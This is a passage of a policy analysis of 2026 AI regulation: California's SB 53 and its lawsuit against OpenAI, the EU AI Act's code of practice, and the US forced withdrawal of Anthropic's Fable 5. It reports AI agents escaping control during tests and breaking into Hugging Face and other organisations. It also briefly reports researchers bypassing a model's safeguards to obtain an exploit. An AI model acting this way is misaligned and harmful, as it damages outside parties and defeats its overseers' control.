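If launching a month early is worth $100 million, a single $1 million penalty will not deter a company, even one that is certain to be caught. The law has to work mainly in other ways. Executives may not want a court to find that they broke their own safety rules, particularly if their company sells to banks and governments or has just listed its shares. Company lawyers can also now tell a manager in a hurry that skipping a test is illegal. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

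### The first alleged violation

In February 2026, the Midas Project, which had earlier checked companies' Seoul pledges, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that was the first it treated as highly capable at hacking under its safety framework. The group argued that the framework required special safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

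OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods, which it did not think this model could. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and the state announced no action at the time.

OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted its ambiguous wording and concluded that the rule did not cover its own model. A court could reject that interpretation, but the attorney general would first have to decide that a $1 million penalty justified bringing the case. Under a stricter statute, companies could still dispute what the rules meant, as they do with ordinary regulations, but they would no longer be interpreting ambiguous wording they had written themselves.

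### Why California sued OpenAI under older laws

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, which seems to be exactly the kind of incident a law on catastrophic risk should cover.

The gap comes from the statute's definition of a "critical safety incident". A loss of control or theft of model weights counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but a break-in at another company that hurts nobody does not. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Legislators kept the definition narrow so that companies would not have to report trivial faults.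 As a result, companies did not have to report a warning that might have helped prevent a later disaster.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. OpenAI was the first major company to ask for changes to the law. The proposal would have covered OpenAI's recent failure, which counts in its favour. But it came only ten days before the legislative session ended, so legislators had little time to act on it.

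Attorney General Rob Bonta could investigate without the amendment. At the end of September he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A coalition of state attorneys general also demanded information about the incident (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the corporation it controls.

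The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

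Bonta also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies while assuring the public that its testing was secure. That closely resembles what SB 53 forbids. The older laws let him describe it as deceiving customers and endangering the public, without having to show that the attack meets the definition of a critical safety incident. They also let him ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests models, which could cost the company far more than $1 million.

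These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the premise. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). He has a point, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's, but a danger being common in an industry does not show that any one company took proper care.

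Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026)). If he is right, even a state that can legally demand documents had trouble learning what happened inside a frontier company. A tester relying on the company's voluntary cooperation would have had less recourse, because it could not have gone to court.

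In early December, the case was less than three weeks old, and no court had decided whether OpenAI broke the law. This is the second time Bonta has used general law against the company, after he relied on charity law in 2025 to change its restructuring. So far, California has put more pressure on OpenAI through these older powers than through its frontier AI statute.

### OpenAI's support for four more bills

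By the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had changed its approach to state regulation. Lehane calls the new approach "reverse federalism". If enough large states pass matching laws, they create a national standard in practice, which Congress can later adopt. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists three elements that states should share: published frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits.

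OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill in May 2026 is the best evidence that the change was real. The bill had not yet passed, and it contained the mandatory audits that California and New York had dropped. Calvin had expected OpenAI to push for a version without the audits. He told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised and that Illinois looked like "a deliberate reset".

On 9 September OpenAI endorsed four Californian bills, as set out in Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Newsom signed all four that month:

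- SB 813, signed on 9 September, sets criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI systems.
- AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.
- SB 1119, signed on 10 September, protects children who use companion chatbots, and requires independent child-safety audits of the companies that run them.
- AB 1864, signed on 30 September, makes companies that synthesise genes check their customers and the genetic material they order.

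Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not backed some of these bills before and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI capabilities. That may well be true, but OpenAI endorsed the four bills after the legislature had passed them, when it could influence only Newsom's signature. He signed two of them on the day of the endorsement. A company gives up little by endorsing a bill that is about to become law anyway, so the endorsement is weak evidence of what it would have accepted earlier.

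California's two auditing laws mostly settle who may audit AI systems. The state must set up a register of auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out audits that state law requires (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). SB 53 still lets frontier companies decide whether to use an auditor. The Business Software Alliance, an industry association, opposed both bills because national and international standards were still developing and California's rules might conflict with them. Waiting for those standards would avoid that conflict, but it would also leave Illinois requiring audits in a profession with few recognised standards. California's rules for auditors and Illinois's audit requirement would work better together than either does alone.

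OpenAI also wants limits on what states do. In July Lehane warned of "mission creep" and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews and national security risks to federal experts. Federal testers have access to secret information that California's government lacks. But until Congress gives them legal authority, his approach would leave frontier models without a government reviewer whose findings companies must obey.

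The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that rich laboratories already do everything OpenAI wants in law, so the rules would burden smaller rivals and hardly affect OpenAI. This standard worry about regulatory capture fits the state laws poorly, because their main duties fall only on large developers, and a start-up with little revenue escapes most of them. The claim that the rules would hardly affect large companies is harder to answer. CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Such laws can stop companies from weakening their current practices, but they won't make them do much more.

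### Money for and against regulation

While OpenAI endorsed state laws, its president, Greg Brockman, was funding opposition to similar ones. He is a major backer of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns against state AI rules. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz also back the network, which said it raised $125 million in 2025. It has spent well over $1 million against the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, and pledged $5 million in Florida's race for governor.

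The Next Web points out that the money is Brockman's, not OpenAI's, and that the two positions are consistent if the aim is to choose which state rules pass. That may be the aim, or Brockman and the company's policy staff may simply disagree. The distinction may not matter much to a legislator. Bores sponsored a law that OpenAI now says it supports, and a group funded by OpenAI's president tried to keep him out of Congress.

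Meta and Google have backed their own super PACs, which had spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races by May 2026, according to Politico. That is more than ten times the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, which the legislature could vote to raise.

Some of the industry's money supports regulation, even though the companies on both sides face similar commercial pressures. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates from both parties who favour AI safeguards. The donation was less than a sixth of what the opposing group, Leading the Future, had raised the year before, and a legislator considering a stricter bill would have noticed that its opponents had more to spend.

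## The European Union's AI Act and its voluntary code of practice

The European Union had binding rules for frontier models before any American state did. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, five months before California's SB 53 took effect. Every developer that puts such a model on the EU market must meet these duties, and can do so by following a voluntary code of practice.

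### What the Act and the code require

The basic duties apply to every general-purpose model. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures or misuse could do harm on a large scale. By default, a model joins this group once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold, which partly answers Governor Newsom's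 objection to the size threshold in SB 1047.

The Act states the heavier duties in a few general phrases. For example, a company must ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for its model, but the Act doesn't specify which attackers it must protect against. The EU published the code of practice in July 2025 to fill in such details. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to developers of models with systemic risk.

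| Subject | Duty under the Act | What the safety and security chapter adds |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave | Use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified ones |
| Managing risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Write a safety framework with risk tiers, and proceed only if the risks are acceptable |
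| Security | Protect the model and its infrastructure adequately | State which attackers the protections should stop, including insiders |
| Incidents | Report serious incidents without undue delay | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Informing the regulator | Keep technical documentation and supply it on request | Send a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by its release |

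Signatories must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company still defines its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable, much as it did under the Seoul pledge, but a regulator now receives the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

The public may learn less under the code than under SB 53. The code only requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to deal with systemic risks. Mistral could therefore sign the code without publishing the framework it had promised in Seoul. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has given one to the regulator.

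### What a company gains by signing

Until Europe's standards bodies produce formal standards, a signatory can point to the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses to sign must show that it has another adequate way of complying, which the Commission assesses. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories get more trust, while other companies can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

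Signing the code does not prove compliance, however. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which revised the Act, states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so officials need not assume that a signatory is obeying the law. A signatory that skipped an outside evaluation the code called for would have to explain how it had met the duty to test the model, and the Commission could fine it for breaking the Act.

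The EU's code of practice is better for the public than Chris Lehane's 2025 proposal to exempt companies in voluntary federal testing from state rules, because signing the code only gives a company an easier way to meet rules that still apply to it.

### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. The European Commission's list had 21 full signatories by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Several of the others are small European firms that are unlikely to train a model with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of the code's reach. The signatories do include most of the leading Western developers.

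Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Kaplan had some basis for this, since the Act requires evaluation but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. But a company that finds one of the code's measures excessive can meet the underlying duty another way, and Meta remains bound by the Act. By refusing, Meta took on more paperwork and probably closer scrutiny, but kept the freedom to argue about what the Act requires.

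xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a public statement in July 2025 it said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright rules an overreach. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. This was an unusual choice for a company whose own safety framework was then months late, and it suggests that the safety chapter was not the part companies found most expensive.

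Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed the code either, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They face the same duties as Meta if they put their models on the European market.

### What the 2026 revision delayed

In July 2026 the EU revised the Act, after a long campaign by businesses for lighter digital rules. The main delay concerns "high-risk" AI systems, a category based on what a system is for rather than how capable the underlying model is. The revision did not give frontier companies more time.

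| Part of the Act | What the revision did |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | Delayed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | Delayed the duties to 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 |
| Staff training in AI | Replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to support their learning |
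| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | Added new prohibitions |
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | No delay |

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists no extra time for general-purpose models among the changes, and the Commission began enforcing the Act's duties for these models on schedule. Under an older concession, models on the market before August 2025 generally still have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Frontier companies replace their models so often that this matters little for their newest ones.

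The revision also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a formal legal act, so the code remains voluntary. It gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sole responsibility for most AI systems that a developer builds on its own model. For those systems, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. A company like OpenAI, which sells products built on its own models, therefore faces a stronger regulator than before.

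### The AI Office's powers and its staff

For the first year that the duties applied, the AI Office could talk to companies about compliance but could not compel them to do anything. British officials were in the same position, but with no date set for it to end. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that during this period OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic was still under pressure to provide access to Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would make sure it got access, if it needed it, once its powers began.

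Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had three main powers over general-purpose models, which Christoph describes as a sequence:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and even its source code.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require safeguards, restrict the model's availability, or have it withdrawn from the market.

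The third power is the one American officials lacked in 2024. A company can still release a model without asking first, so this is not licensing. The Commission can also accept a company's voluntary commitments and make them legally binding without years of litigation.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and that refusing a request is enough to incur a fine. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If launching a month early is worth $100 million, a $600 million fine would deter the company as long as it expected more than a one-in-six chance of paying it.

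That chance depends partly on staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit with the new powers had 36 people in July. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The EU was expanding the office as its powers began, and a panel of 60 independent scientists can assist it. The revised Act requires the office to have adequate resources, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum.

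It helps that a single regulator, the Commission, supervises frontier models directly. National authorities in 27 countries enforce Europe's data protection law, some of them slowly, and countries have been slow on AI too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission who their contact point for AI supervision would be, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. This delay mostly affects parts of the Act that don't cover frontier models.

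### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their heavier duties. The Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

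A harder test came that summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations. It isn't clear how promptly the EU learned of these incidents. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out about OpenAI's from a company blog post. But a Commission official said that both companies had told the Commission privately before going public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Both accounts could be partly right if the companies gave notice shortly before publishing and nobody told Parliament.

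The companies then disclosed documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine against any developer of a general-purpose model.

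The companies have a serious legal defence because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Stanciuc gives the opposing argument that the break-ins could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption would also be harder to apply to any model already on sale in Europe. One of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, while the other, more capable model was unreleased.

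The code goes further on this point than the most restrictive reading of the Act. Signatories agree to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including its development, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act. If the exemption covers the tests, the companies' promise to manage risk during development would be no easier to enforce than the pledges they made in Seoul.

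### Did voluntary practice shape the law?

The code is good evidence for defenders of voluntary commitments. Companies wrote safety frameworks first, the Seoul pledge spread them, and the code then made a similar framework part of the standard way to comply with a binding law. Officials would have found it much harder to specify risk tiers and matching safeguards if no company had tried them.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before the White House pledges or the first company framework, and legislators settled its main duties while most frameworks were still unwritten. Voluntary practice therefore did not produce the law itself, though companies' experience later helped to determine how developers should comply with it. Britain also had experience of testing, but it had not first decided to impose duties on developers, and it still has no such law.

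Critics complain that the companies had too much influence over the code. During the drafting, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory objected that the big developers got their own workshops with the drafters. When the code came out, Virkkunen tried to persuade companies to sign it by promoting it as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", IAPP reported.

The code seems to reflect more than industry's own preferences. Independent experts drafted it, and Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the 2024 open letter, helped lead the work on safety. It also keeps outside evaluation, which California and New York dropped from their laws under pressure. But it lets companies make the most important judgement, how much risk is acceptable, and there is no publicly known case of the AI Office rejecting a company's answer.

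The complaint that enforcement is slow is fair counting from August 2025, when the duties began. Counting from August 2026, the AI Office has moved about as fast as the Commission did under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms. Duties under that law began in August 2023. The Commission opened a case against X within months and issued its first fine against the company in December 2025, two years after opening the case. At that pace, a decision on the summer's break-ins would come around the end of 2028, when both companies will probably have replaced the models involved several times.

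## The 2026 executive order and the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government sent a letter that forced two Anthropic models off the market, ten days after President Trump had signed an executive order disclaiming any licensing requirement. European officials, by contrast, did not gain the power to take a frontier model off the market until two years after their law entered into force.

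### The alarm over Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Only selected organisations could use it, mainly to repair software before attackers found the same flaws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve chairman, called a meeting of Wall Street chief executives to warn them about the danger, according to LeoDex's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order on Cybersecurity and Model Review*.

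Despite Anthropic's restraint, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched these abilities by early May and Chinese developers were racing to catch up, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported. The Trump administration, which had promised to leave the industry alone, began planning to examine models before release. Trump cancelled a signing ceremony on 21 May because he worried that the draft order would weaken America's lead in AI, The Next Web reports. The draft would have given the government 90 days with a model. The version he signed on 2 June allows up to 30, a cut that did much to overcome the industry's doubts, according to press coverage cited in Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*.

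### What Trump ordered on 2 June

In Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), Trump gave several agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for developers and a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the benchmark to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, developers can ask for such a decision, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

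In section 3(c) of the order, Trump stated that nothing in that section authorised a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This assurance doesn't stop officials from restricting a model under another law, and under section 5(c) the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

The 30 days come before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners, not before its public release. Just Security notes that Trump set no limit on how long the partners-only stage could last, so a model might never reach the public. The Congressional Research Service raised the concern that major developers might decline to take part.

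### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few organisations for defensive work. The US government and UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the release, much as they had tested earlier Anthropic models by agreement. Officials also tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

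The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, even one of its own employees in the United States. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) reports that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Transformer argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted it.

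Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Lutnick had not given specific details of the danger. The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, one of its business partners. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but it named the models it tested, and the government has published no evidence against its findings.

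Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

Anthropic had by then promised the government earlier access to important models, staff to work beside its testers, and computing power for its research. These commitments were voluntary in that no law required them, but Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market, so they are poor evidence of what it would have offered without that pressure.

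### The law behind the letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to American companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The department had never used one to restrict access to an AI model.

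Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Export regulations also allow officials to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that Mythos's reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for fearing this. However, Lutnick's order applied to every foreign national in the world, not only to military intelligence users in those countries.

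It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user receives the model's answers but not its weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have that power.

The department could reply that a foreign company can copy many of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on the first model's answers to a huge number of questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

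Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, so the suit had little left to stop. Officials can use the department's argument again unless a court rules against it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call, and declined to confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), he also acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require them to.

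Kessler said that judging a model's risks was CAISI's job. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both its old and its new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong, but this is only the company's paraphrase. If it is accurate, CAISI's assessment was an odd basis for a worldwide ban, although strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap.

### OpenAI waits for clearance

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented on Mythos 5. At the government's request, OpenAI offered the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that two White House offices had raised concerns and that the administration would approve customers case by case. OpenAI called this a short-term step and wrote in *Previewing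 GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

The administration cleared OpenAI's model for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Officials had issued no public order and cited no legal authority. The left-leaning think tank argues that OpenAI didn't need an order because it had just seen what the government did to Anthropic.

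Kessler's testimony supports this interpretation. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in Trump's order. He was describing export controls as the consequence of refusing a voluntary review.

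For these two companies, the arrangement therefore worked much like licensing. Lee (2026) reached that conclusion in late June in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. So did the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), which adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Under an ordinary licensing law, applicants can read the conditions for approval.

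### The framework that companies could not photograph

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. The next day, officials showed it to selected companies but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies had sent back edits to an earlier draft, but at the meeting they could not scan or photograph the final text.

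Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. Reviewers must keep the models in high-security environments and log who uses them. Officials from several offices take part, and they encouraged companies to submit versions close to the planned release. That should make the tests more realistic, though it leaves less time to fix a serious problem before launch. A later Axios *Scoop* (September 2026) found that companies had no process for publicly reporting pre-release incidents, even after the break-in at Hugging Face.

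Open-weight models are exempt from review. According to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), officials told companies that the review might cover these models later. UK AISI found that open models are only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If that gap doesn't grow, the abilities that officials review in a closed model will soon be available in an open model that they don't review.

Keeping the framework secret also helps the companies that have seen it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Nolan (2026) writes that smaller laboratories have complained as well. Large companies helped to edit rules that their smaller competitors cannot read, which is a form of regulatory capture that critics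 of AI licensing have long feared.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the documents in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text and legal basis, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for access, but not the classified benchmark. The government soon released 132 pages, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in early November the White House declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with the group.

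The public has also lost a source of information. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). OpenAI, by contrast, published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face break-in within about six weeks, and let METR and another research group publish their own analysis. In that case, at least, OpenAI told the public more about the incident than the government has about how it reviews models.

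### Real danger, arbitrary power or revenge

Officials described the withdrawal as a response to a real danger, and some critics partly agree. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But officials gave two different reasons for it, one of which was the method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. If that was the main worry, officials should also have been worried about the weaker models that could produce the same results.

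The other reason came from an official quoted by Axios, who said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. This fits the events better, since it would explain why officials had asked Anthropic to wait, why they also held back GPT-5.6, and why both restrictions ended so soon. Delaying a powerful hacking tool while defenders repair critical systems is reasonable, but it has little to do with the foreign spies in Lutnick's letter, and officials could have stated this aim openly.

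The Hugging Face break-in confirmed that such models can be dangerous. It also showed that the government's review, which decides when customers get a model, does not control what the model does inside the company. GPT-5.6 Sol, which officials cleared on 8 July, took part in the attack during OpenAI's own tests.

Transformer considers the episode the worst version of licensing, because officials acted after the release, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone. The record largely supports both criticisms. Anthropic had submitted its model for testing and could not have known which standard it would fail. The complaint that nobody could appeal is not entirely right, since a customer did go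 to court, but Anthropic's way back to the market was to negotiate with the officials who had shut it out.

The suspicion of retaliation comes from a separate dispute. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to set limits on military uses of its models. Fortune (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth refused to change the designation in early June and that a court fight over it was unresolved. Just Security noted speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, and Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the administration's past retaliation against AI companies is a reason not to trust it now.

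The best evidence against retaliation is that two weeks later the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel. The White House had also been looking in the spring for ways to let agencies use Anthropic's new models despite the designation. However, the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch, but sent Anthropic an order three days after its launch. Anthropic had reportedly refused an earlier request to wait, which may explain the difference. Retaliation therefore isn't needed to explain what happened, but it could have made officials quicker to act.

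Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell a fair decision from a vindictive one. If officials had published a threshold in advance, outsiders could have checked whether Fable 5 crossed it and whether GPT-5.5 did too. The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart.

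In mid-2024 no US official could keep a dangerous model off the market, but two years later the Commerce Department did so in an evening. Critics of voluntary commitments had wanted someone outside the companies to have the power to stop them, and in that narrow sense they got it. But accountable oversight also needs published rules that a court can apply. A penalty makes companies more careful only if they know what will trigger it. When they don't know, their safest strategy is to please the officials in charge. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces".

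### The safeguards critics ask for

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but she wants the review to follow rules. The Center for American Progress makes similar demands.

| Safeguard | What the critics propose | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | A public description of the abilities that trigger a review, with detailed tests kept secret | A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework |
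| Limits on duration | A fixed maximum, after which the company may release the model unless officials invoke a specific law | Up to 30 days for the first review, but no limit on the partners-only stage |
| Disclosure | Prompt public notice of any restriction, with reasons, and yearly figures on reviews and results | Anthropic announced the order itself, and the press published the letter four days later |
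| Appeal and judicial review | Written reasons, an appeal to a different authority, and access to the courts | Private negotiation, and one customer's lawsuit |
| A check by Congress | The possibility of overriding a restriction | Hearings and letters asking for information |

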